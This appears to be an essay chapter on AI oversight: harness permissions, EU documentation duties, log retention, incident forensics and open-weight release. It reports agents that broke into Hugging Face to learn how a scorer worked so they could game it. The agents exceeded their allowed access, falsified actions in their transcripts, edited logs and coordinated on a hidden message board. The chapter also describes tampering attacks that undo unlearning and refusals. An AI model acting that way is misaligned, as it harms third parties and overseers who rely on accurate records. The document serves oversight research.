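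Breeze is the closest of the three to the wholesaler's assistant. HubSpot supplies the platform, OpenAI supplies the models, and the business fills in templates and chooses the triggers. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the business has no way to inspect how the underlying model behaves. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product that neither side fully controls. Comet looks worst on paper because it combines the most independence with the least published testing. Nobody ran the three products through the same tests, so we can't tell which causes the least harm.

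### How a wrapper limits harm and records actions

If an office sends a model 500 requests a day and the model picks the wrong customer in one of every 1,000, it will make that mistake about once every two days. Each mistake affects one customer if the tool can edit only one record at a time, but a single bad call could change the terms of all 40,000 if it can edit the whole list. The harness can do a lot to prevent that without any change to the model. For example, it might let the assistant read every record but edit only payment terms, and refuse any change above 90 days.

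Approval also helps if people read the requests. If the clerks catch 80% of the wrong changes, one gets through about every ten working days instead of every two. They may stop reading after hundreds of correct requests, so it would be better to require approval only for changes that are large or hard to undo, and to include the customer's full name and number in each request.

Some products already have restrictions of this kind. According to Staufer and colleagues, Claude Code starts with permission only to read files, asks before it edits one or runs a command, and can write only inside the folder where the user started it. Breeze works mainly with internal databases, which limits the harm it can do outside the business. But many platforms let customers choose the restrictions. For seven of the 13 business agents, the documentation describes guardrail options but no sandbox, and a small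 firm that accepts the default settings may never look at those options.

Tools also create records that plain chat doesn't. If a clerk asks a chatbot which customer record to change and then edits the database by hand, the developer has a conversation and the database company has an edit under the clerk's name. Neither record shows that the advice led to the edit, so the developer has to guess what the clerk did with the answer. When an assistant makes the change itself, the builder can log the exact call, and the database company has its own separate record of the change. An overseer can then count wrong edits and measure how often people reverse them.

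### What the EU requires developers to pass on

An application builder needs information about the model before it can choose sensible permissions. The EU's AI Act, whose current text on this is on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires developers of general-purpose models to maintain up-to-date documentation and make it available to builders who intend to integrate the models. The documentation must give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers may still protect trade secrets. The duty does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence with public weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The law firm Steptoe notes that the July 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk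 systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in force.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents. Most of the items would help an engineer connect the model:

- its intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, licence, release date and methods of distribution
- its architecture, its number of parameters (roughly, its weights), and the formats and maximum sizes of its inputs and outputs
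- the tools, infrastructure and software versions needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated them

The builder of the wholesaler's assistant would learn from this how long a conversation can get before the harness has to shorten it. The builder would not necessarily learn how reliably the model follows an instruction after compaction, or how often it confuses two similar names. The list contains no test results, known incidents, description of safeguards or access to logs. A developer might have to supply some of this anyway to give builders a "good understanding" of the model's limitations, but that phrase is open to interpretation. Article 53 requires developers to document their evaluation results, but in a separate file that they must give to the authorities on request.

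The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into a *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item for the EU's AI Office, for national authorities or for builders. Builders get their items without asking, while the authorities have to request theirs. Only the authorities can get the developer's reasons for its main training choices, its measures for detecting bias in the data, and evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of the weights. That evidence would help a builder confirm which model it is paying for. The form has no row for evaluation results.

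The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of that part of the Code, also commits signatories to answer builders' requests for further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. This covers only information builders need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, and trade secrets remain protected. A builder that fine-tunes the model may become the provider of the modified version, in which case its documentation duties cover only the modification.

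Article 53 covers what the developer tells the builder about a model. It doesn't require the builder to pass anything on to the wholesaler or the clerk, and it doesn't help the five parties combine their logs after a mistake. Other parts of the Act place duties on providers and users of high-risk systems, but an assistant that edits payment terms may not count as high-risk.

A builder should therefore request information from the developer before signing a contract, while it can still choose another model. It could ask which harness and permissions the developer used in its tests, how the model performs after compaction, what errors it makes when it edits records, and what similar incidents other builders have reported. The developer can answer the first question from its own files. It may never have measured the editing errors, and the Code doesn't clearly require it to run a new test. Other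 builders' incidents may be confidential, but the developer could give a count by type without naming the builders.

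## Keeping records and reconstructing an incident

Anyone investigating a mistake like the wholesaler's weeks after it happened has only the records that still exist. Which records survive depends on the stage and on decisions people made before the mistake.

| Stage | Who may hold the record | What may be impossible to establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer alone | Whether the developer's account is complete |
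| External evaluation | The evaluator and the developer | What the model did in runs that neither side saved |
| Limited release | The selected customers and the developer | What happened at a customer that kept nothing |
| General sale through an API | The customer, and the developer if its terms allow | Whether separate requests were part of one plan |
| Sale through a cloud platform | The customer, the platform, the developer, or only some of them | Which company ever had the prompts |
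| Product with tools | Several companies, each with a part | Why a request led to a particular action, if nobody can match the logs |
| Published weights | Whoever runs the copy | Nearly everything, if that person kept no log |

### Three kinds of investigator

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) classify investigations by what the investigator can access. They use the same three labels as evaluators, but their grey-box investigator sees none of the network's internals and works from records of the system in use.

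| Access | Typical investigator | Evidence | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The developer, examining its own model | Weights, checkpoints, training data and training logs, as well as records of use | Whether a suspicious sign inside the model really caused the behaviour |
| Grey-box | A company that deployed another company's model | Prompts, hidden instructions, tool calls, settings and the documents the system searched | Whether the fault was in the model itself |
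| Black-box | A regulator or outside response team | Inputs, outputs, timing and the reported version name | What caused the behaviour, and whether the model available now is the one that did the harm |

Their running example is an imaginary financial firm whose assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning data and reports this with high confidence. The firm can show that a suspect document in its files doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show a pattern of harm but not its cause, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

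The example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose the cause themselves. They describe their workflow as a first scaffold that nobody has yet tried on a collection of real investigations. Their confidence grades also don't account for the investigator's interests. The developer has the best evidence but may also have the most to lose from what it shows, so a regulator has good reason to ask for the records behind a "high confidence" finding.

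They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, so that investigators know what to collect first. The contents of the processor's memory disappear first, followed by the exact text the model was given, network traffic, and the working memory of the surrounding software. Logs, document stores and saved action traces last longer, and weights and training data last longest. The developer usually holds the most durable evidence, so the party that first notices the harm can seldom reach it.

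I would prioritize the exact text in an investigation, because the developer can recompute activations from it, but nothing can replace the text if it is lost. How long the logs are kept depends mostly on contracts.

### Who keeps the prompts and answers

Developers usually keep some API traffic for a time to check it for abuse. Zero data retention exempts approved customers from this. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also promises not to let staff review these customers' prompts and answers, and not to train on them unless the customer opts in. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

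A customer with zero data retention may still leave data behind. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* points out that OpenAI's documentation excludes some features from the arrangement, and that stored conversations, files and batches follow their own rules. If the assistant sends data to another company's tool, that company's policy applies. An investigator should ask about each feature the customer used before concluding that no data survives.

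Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell other companies' models through their cloud platforms. The platform, the developer, both or neither may then keep the prompts and answers. A promise on the developer's website may cover only its own API, and a platform's general policy may have exceptions for particular models. Before signing, a buyer should get written confirmation, for the exact model, of which company stores the content, how long it is kept, whose staff can read it, and who would release it to an investigator. A dated copy of the terms is also worth saving, because an investigator will need the ones that applied on the day of the incident.

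Developers can set special data-retention conditions for their strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. According to The Indian Express, a small group of approved reviewers could read the data, and a log they could not alter recorded each session. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow. It then moved to soften the rule with a planned programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which companies with zero data retention would keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until the programme was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic retaining any data.

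### Why one request at a time is not enough

Anthropic and OpenAI both want to look at more than one request because some dangerous behaviour is visible only across several. For example, if an agent carries on after a user tells it to stop, each later action may look like ordinary work, and a filter whose input doesn't include the instruction to stop has no basis for flagging them.

Weak signs of misuse can also add up. Suppose that one account in 10,000 is misusing a model, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from such an account as from an ordinary one. After one such request, the probability of misuse is still only about 0.02%. Ten such requests, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the probability becomes

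1,024 / (1,024 + 9,999) ≈ 9%.

A filter that evaluates each request separately and keeps no record can never put the probability that an account is malicious above 0.02%. But even with all ten requests combined, about ten out of 11 accounts flagged at this level would be innocent. A system that combines evidence across requests therefore needs a good way to handle false alarms.

### The case for deleting early

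Customers have strong reasons to want their data deleted. They send these models health records, financial records, business plans and unpublished research. Much of this data is about other people, such as patients, who didn't choose the AI company and may not know it exists. If nobody keeps the data, a thief can't steal it, an employee can't browse it and a court can't order anyone to produce it. The record of human review that Anthropic offered would discourage browsing, but it wouldn't prevent theft or court orders.

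Retained data can also be misused by the people it was meant to help. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the surveillance company Flock Safety cut its retention to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of police abuse. The article also says that provider retention is hard to approve under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and under rules for health and financial records.

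Keeping everything also mostly burdens innocent people. In the example above, the developer would store the data of 9,999 ordinary accounts for every one that misused the model. I think the developer should by default keep a hospital's data only briefly. The hospital can still keep its own record, under the same protections as its other patient files, and give an investigator the relevant part.

### Private Safety Processing

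OpenAI previewed a system of this general kind, called Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. It automatically looks for patterns across a customer's related interactions. Under zero data retention, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content itself, encrypted with keys only the customer holds.

When the software flags something, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and may share relevant content with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

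This protects privacy well as long as nobody disputes the alert. If someone does, an innocent customer may have to give up some confidentiality to clear its name. A guilty customer can decline to share anything, and might also delete its content, since the announcement sets no minimum period for keeping it. OpenAI would then have only a category and a severity, which would be of very little use to an investigator.

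OpenAI has not published a false-positive rate and, as The Indian Express notes, has barely explained how the system will handle false positives. Customers can't tell from the announcement who would decide an appeal or how long it would take. The Next Web points out that outsiders also can't check the central claim that the system can follow patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September but does not appear to have published it. Microsoft and Databricks, reportedly among the early testers, may know more.

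### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of record-keeping because the company that owned the attacking agents had saved much of what the agents wrote. Investigators learned a great deal about the break-in, but only after asking for more data several times.

Hugging Face began its investigation without access to the model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it first learned of the attack through AI-assisted detection, and that it brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. It later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, dated 9 to 13 July, from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used. Hugging Face inferred from these actions that the agents' goal was to steal the solutions to their test, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging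 Face* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a security tool raised an early alert on 27 June, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to the same cybersecurity evaluation, ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Better record retention would not have helped, because staff had read the record.

OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. An alert on 19 July had led OpenAI to files containing Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It also confirmed that its own investigation had found an OpenAI server name and an outside account that OpenAI had identified. The match depended on the same identifiers appearing in both companies' records, so neither company could have made it alone.

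#### What the outside investigators could read

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their reasoning and their actions from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded how well the safeguards worked, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

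They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data. At first they got about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then about 200 more. By the end of their third visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board the agents had used to communicate. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

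Because the message board was kept separately from the transcripts, the investigators could use it to estimate how much the transcripts were missing. They drew messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agent responsible for only three of them. OpenAI's more thorough search found six. The selected transcripts clearly covered only a minority of the attack, and reading them alone would not have revealed this.

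OpenAI then provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators matched 99 of 100 sampled messages to a likely author in this set. They concluded that its agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since the exact 95% confidence interval starts at about 94.6%, but the larger set was clearly an improvement. Regulators could ask for the same check whenever a company selects the evidence.

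#### What they established

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A scan of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which an agent did.

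The raw reasoning also changed the explanation of the motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers they needed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI wasn't using such a check. Hugging Face's explanation was reasonable given the actions it could see, but those actions couldn't reveal the agents' belief. OpenAI's own report also describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, so even people with the full record can summarise it differently.

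#### What they could not establish

Several gaps remained, for different reasons:

- **Earlier messages.** On 6 July OpenAI replaced the compromised server, which erased the live message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement.
- **Exact times.** The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed approximate ones and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
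- **Why many agents stopped.** A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs, but they don't know what.
- **How the model would behave in a rerun.** OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so the investigators couldn't ask it anything or repeat a session.
- **Whether every record was genuine.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that the agents had falsified. The falsified actions they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They found no successful attempt to edit a transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out.

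The falsified actions are a serious problem for anyone who relies on an action trace. Agents also edited some logs they could access, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. An overseer should therefore check whether the agent can access the system that keeps the trace.

The amount of text was another limit. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, at about five bytes per token, they would take up only 33 gigabytes, but one person reading 250 words a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 160 years to read them. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI gave them.

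Those agents ran on Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have caught a lie. In a future case, I'd want a model from another developer to repeat at least the main scans. The investigated model's developer would have to allow that, since it means showing the model's raw reasoning to a rival's model.

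#### What the public could read

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgements while drafting, but they stand by their findings.

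Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions, which told each agent to use only one specified vulnerability, but readers can't check the wording. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and such work is often legally protected from disclosure.

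A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigators' report called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States, compelled by law if necessary. The investigators thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. Both views seem fair to me. OpenAI supplied far more evidence than it had first offered and allowed damaging findings to appear. But it also had a say in the questions, and the agreed list didn't include whether its safeguards and repairs were adequate.

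METR had proposed a broader investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists further questions, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

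### The Medicare portal

In the second case, an OpenAI system accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

OpenAI therefore learned of the access between 44 and 74 days after it happened. The government learned of it 84 days after the access, between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did. A log kept for 30 days would have been deleted by 18 July, before anyone knew it mattered. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, so a 30-day log would have been enough. These comparisons are only about timing, since retention terms for customers don't necessarily apply to a developer's own runs.

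The delay also affects evidence that OpenAI doesn't hold. A website's operator usually has no reason to save old access logs until somebody reports a problem. If the portal's operator had kept its logs for 60 days, they would have expired on 17 August, more than three weeks before the government heard from OpenAI. OpenAI's record could then show what its system sent, but nobody could check it against what the portal received.

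A company may need time to confirm that an incident is real and to identify whom to tell. When the facts are clear, it can give notice quickly. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, which was easier because Hugging Face had already announced a break-in. In less certain cases, a developer could send a short early warning, ask the other party to preserve its logs, and send the full account later.

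The dates don't show what information the system received, whether it changed anything, or why OpenAI took until August to notice. Answering those questions would require the records themselves.

### The minimum record

An investigator needs seven things from any system that can act.

| Item | What to save | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact checkpoint, harness and settings, and a copy of the checkpoint | Whether a later test is of the same system |
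| Instructions | Everything the model was given, including hidden instructions, tool descriptions and messages from other agents | Whether someone asked for the action, or set an impossible task |
| Reasoning | The raw chain of thought, or an encrypted block that the developer can still open | What the model appeared to be trying to do |
| Action trace | Each tool call and result, recorded where the agent can't change it | What the system did |
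| Filter decisions | What each filter or monitor flagged, what it let through, and who or what stopped a run | Whether a safeguard missed the problem, or a person overruled it |
| Times | A time for each action, from a common clock | What came first, and which entries in two companies' logs belong together |
| Account | The person, agent and login responsible for each action | Who was acting, and whom to warn |

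Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a stronger version of the first item, a verifiable link between a particular behaviour and the model, settings and documents that produced it. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents and automatic logging good enough to reconstruct how the system functioned, but it doesn't define such a link. Systems outside those rules could cause the same kind of harm.

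No single company has to hold all seven items. The developer could keep the version, filter decisions, times and account, which take up little space and contain none of the conversation. These records still show when and how much a customer was working, so they need some protection. The customer or application builder could keep the instructions, encrypted reasoning and action trace and, as soon as anyone raises an alarm, stop deleting them.

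The 84 days in the Medicare case suggest that a month is too short to keep records from systems that can act on other people's computers, though one case isn't enough to set a retention period. I'd start with six months for those systems and a shorter period for plain chat.

The developer could also keep a hash of each exchange, made with a secret random value so that nobody could identify the text by guessing. An investigator could then check whether the customer's copy had been altered, without the developer having kept the conversation. If the customer had deleted an exchange, the hash would show that it was missing, but not what it had contained.

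## Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders get most of the access that evaluators would otherwise have to negotiate for. But the developer, which until then saw more than anyone else, now sees almost nothing of what people do with the model.

The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During those two weeks, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

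### What outsiders gain and the developer loses

Anyone with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 can read its activations, calculate gradients and fine-tune it, with no query or time limits. The file doesn't change, so another laboratory can repeat a test on the same model a year later. Auditors also get the trusted reference copy they need for identity tests. A company that runs the model itself can save every prompt, raw chain of thought and tool call without sending any of it to Z.ai.

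Outsiders with the weights of two versions can also look for what changed inside the network. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai also writes that the cyber ability developed faster than it expected, but researchers would need the checkpoints between the two versions to find out when it developed.

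In return, Z.ai gives up its usage logs and its power to close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these options as permanently lost. Z.ai can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and people who rely on a flaw have a reason not to. It also can't know how others have altered their copies.

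### The parts of an open model

Solaiman's scale puts downloadable models and fully open ones at different levels. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, any of which can be accompanied by documentation, safeguards and licences. A developer can publish one part and keep the rest, which matters to overseers because each part helps them answer a different question.

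| Part | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Final weights | What can this model do, including after someone alters it? |
| Earlier checkpoints | When in training did a behaviour appear? |
| Training data | Did the model work out an answer or copy it? Whose data did the developer use? |
| Training code | How did the developer produce this behaviour, and could others reproduce it? |
| Evaluation data and code | Did the developer's tests measure what it claims? |
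| Documentation, including internal test results | What did the developer know when it published? |
| Licence | Who may use the model, and for what? |

GLM-5.3's model card gives scores on 16 capability benchmarks, with detailed notes on the test settings. It contains no results from the two weeks of safety testing, so a reader can't tell what Z.ai found or changed. Publishing every part wouldn't restore the usage records either. Basdevant and colleagues classify telemetry, the automatic collection of data about use, as part of the product built around the model, so only the people who run that product have the data.

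### What tampering found and questions missed

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much an auditor can miss by only asking a model questions. They took a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They were trying to remove knowledge of biology that could also help someone cause harm. This gave them 65 models to attack, made up of eight checkpoints from each method and one model from earlier work.

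Five of the attacks changed only the wording of the request. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. Che and colleagues then gave each model a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing scores about 0.25. The table below shows results for the original model and the best checkpoint from four of the methods. The last column is a score for written conversation, from 0 to 1.

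| Model | Asked directly | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Che and colleagues scored each method by how much biology it removed without harming the rest of the model:

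U = ([B(M) − B(M′)] − [G(M) − G(M′)]) / [B(M) − B(guess)].

B is the biology score, G a weighted average of three general tests, M the original model and M′ the altered one. A perfect result is U = 1. Rerouting lowered B from 0.70 to 0.26 but G only from 0.65 to 0.64, so U = (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45 ≈ 0.96, the best of the eight.

That score looks much less impressive after tampering. If a model answers what it knows and guesses the rest, a test score of s means it knows (s − 0.25)/0.75 of the answers. An auditor using the best input attack would conclude that the rerouted model knew 4% of the answers. Tampering raised that estimate to 55%, close to the original model's 60%. Ordinary questioning may reveal even less than 4%, because two of the five input attacks use the model's gradients to choose their wording, which a customer with a chat window couldn't do.

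Fine-tuning was especially effective, and Che and colleagues used it to undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps. Some of that fine-tuning used biology papers, so the model may have learned new material as well as recovered what it had known, though it could learn little in 16 steps. The study also tested only one small model, and doing well on a multiple-choice test is far from being able to make anything dangerous.

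TAR resisted tampering best, but its conversation score had collapsed, so few people would want to use it. Tests of tamper resistance should therefore also measure a model's usefulness, as the toolkit *TamperBench* (2026) does. Developers haven't always tested for tampering before publishing weights. Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include it, according to Che and colleagues. Reviewers of a planned publication should ask for tampering results, since anyone who downloads the weights can try the same attacks.

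### Should a developer wait?

Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that some models will therefore be too risky to publish, at least at first. They think staged release and research access through an interface could provide many of the same benefits with less risk.

Delaying publication helps only if something improves in the meantime, and stronger refusals add little protection. AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times. So Z.ai's two weeks of hardening probably did little to stop a determined attacker. The security partners could do more good by using the time to fix other people's software. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3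 sfida i big dell’AI* reports Z.ai's claim that its models found 2,436 flaws across 269 projects, but two weeks is not long to repair that many.

Fixing a flaw can even help attackers for a while, because the code for a repair often becomes public before users receive the update, and attackers can work out the flaw from it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs to Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Open weights make it easy for an outside group to run a check like that, but the weights had been public for two months by the time Epoch published this on 29 October.

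Independent checking is still the best argument for publishing the weights. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both tested GLM-5.2. CAISI concluded that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was well behind the best closed American models. Seger and colleagues propose access through an interface instead, but this seems to work less well in practice than in theory, because developers have often decided how long evaluators get and which questions they may investigate. However, outsiders who study GLM-5.3 learn mostly about that model, and can't use its weights to check OpenAI's account of Astra.

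Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests. The company's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. His argument is more convincing for organisations with few security staff. Hugging Face has skilled engineers, so its experience is a poor guide to how a hospital would cope.

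The claim that openness spreads power is harder to judge. Publishing the weights lets customers leave a supplier, and competition among hosts can lower prices. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. But customers who can run a model cheaply still have no say in what its developer trains next. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) argues that large firms publish models for strategic reasons and may keep much of their power, although competition between them could spread skills and technology to others. His paper offers a framework but doesn't measure how much power has moved.

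Prominent advocates on both sides also have money at stake, though either side could be right. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that Huang, whose company sells the chips that open models run on, has urged the US government to avoid "premature restrictions". Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells access to closed models, warns that capable open models could help people make biological weapons.

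If a model adds little to what people can already download, delaying the release of its weights gains little and holds up outside researchers. If it would clearly extend what attackers can do, the developer should wait until a set condition is met, such as users having received the most urgent repairs. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a related arrangement, in which American laboratories would get legal protection to cooperate on security and in exchange would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. That would work only if the evaluators tested the models by tampering with them as well as by prompting them.

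Review before release is most valuable for open models, because nobody can withdraw the weights if a later review finds a problem. But Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the US government's voluntary review of advanced models would exclude open ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, meaning that the open model scored higher in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled data.

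That test is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model to score higher outright. Developers of open models may also tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often run open models through outside hosts, and a host that serves a degraded copy would make the gap look larger than it is.

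On cyber abilities, AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks and by nearly seven on a long simulated attack. AISI's earlier internal tests, on models from January to September 2025, had found a gap of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Z.ai's comparison makes the model look closer, with a score of 84.5 against Fable 5's 83.8 on a test of finding flaws. But Z.ai tested Fable with fallback on, so a weaker model may have answered some of the requests. The comparison is therefore a better measure of what the public can buy than of what Anthropic's model can do.

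This lag limits what a closed developer can achieve by restricting its own model. AISI calls it preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. If defenders need six months to repair their software and an open model catches up in four, they are exposed for two. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026, and a lag of four to seven months would have ended their head start between August and November. The head start probably lasted more than four months. If Epoch counts back from GLM-5.3's release, that model matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

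Once an open model matches a closed one, restrictions on the closed model mostly inconvenience honest customers. They may still stop careless attackers who would rather open an account than run the open model on their own machines. When a developer reviews its restrictions, it should therefore consider which models people can download at that time.

### What anyone can still monitor

The platform that distributes the weights can count downloads and list derived models. At one point, GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones. The download count doesn't measure how many people use the model, because one engineer may download it ten times and one company's copy may serve thousands of people. The list of derived models includes only those that people chose to upload and link to the original, and someone who removes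 the model's refusals in order to commit crimes has no reason to do either.

Companies that host the model for others can see more, including prompts if they keep them, and they can close accounts. Many people will rent access from these companies because the hardware is expensive. KIberblick gives 217 GB of memory as the minimum for GLM-5.3, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Z.ai also keeps a little influence over hosting, because its licence requires some hosting companies above a revenue threshold to pass its security review. The licence does little to stop a criminal who runs the model on a private server.

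Incident reports cover some of the private use, but victims usually see what an attacker did and not which model helped. Researchers at the security company Dream did identify open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. To estimate how many incidents go unreported, an overseer could compare two independent lists. If one has a incidents, the other b, and m appear on both, the total is roughly

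N ≈ ab/m.

With 40 incidents on one list, 30 on the other and six on both, the estimated total is 200. The two lists together contain 64, so about 136 would be missing. The true number would probably be higher, because large incidents tend to appear on both lists and quiet ones on neither.
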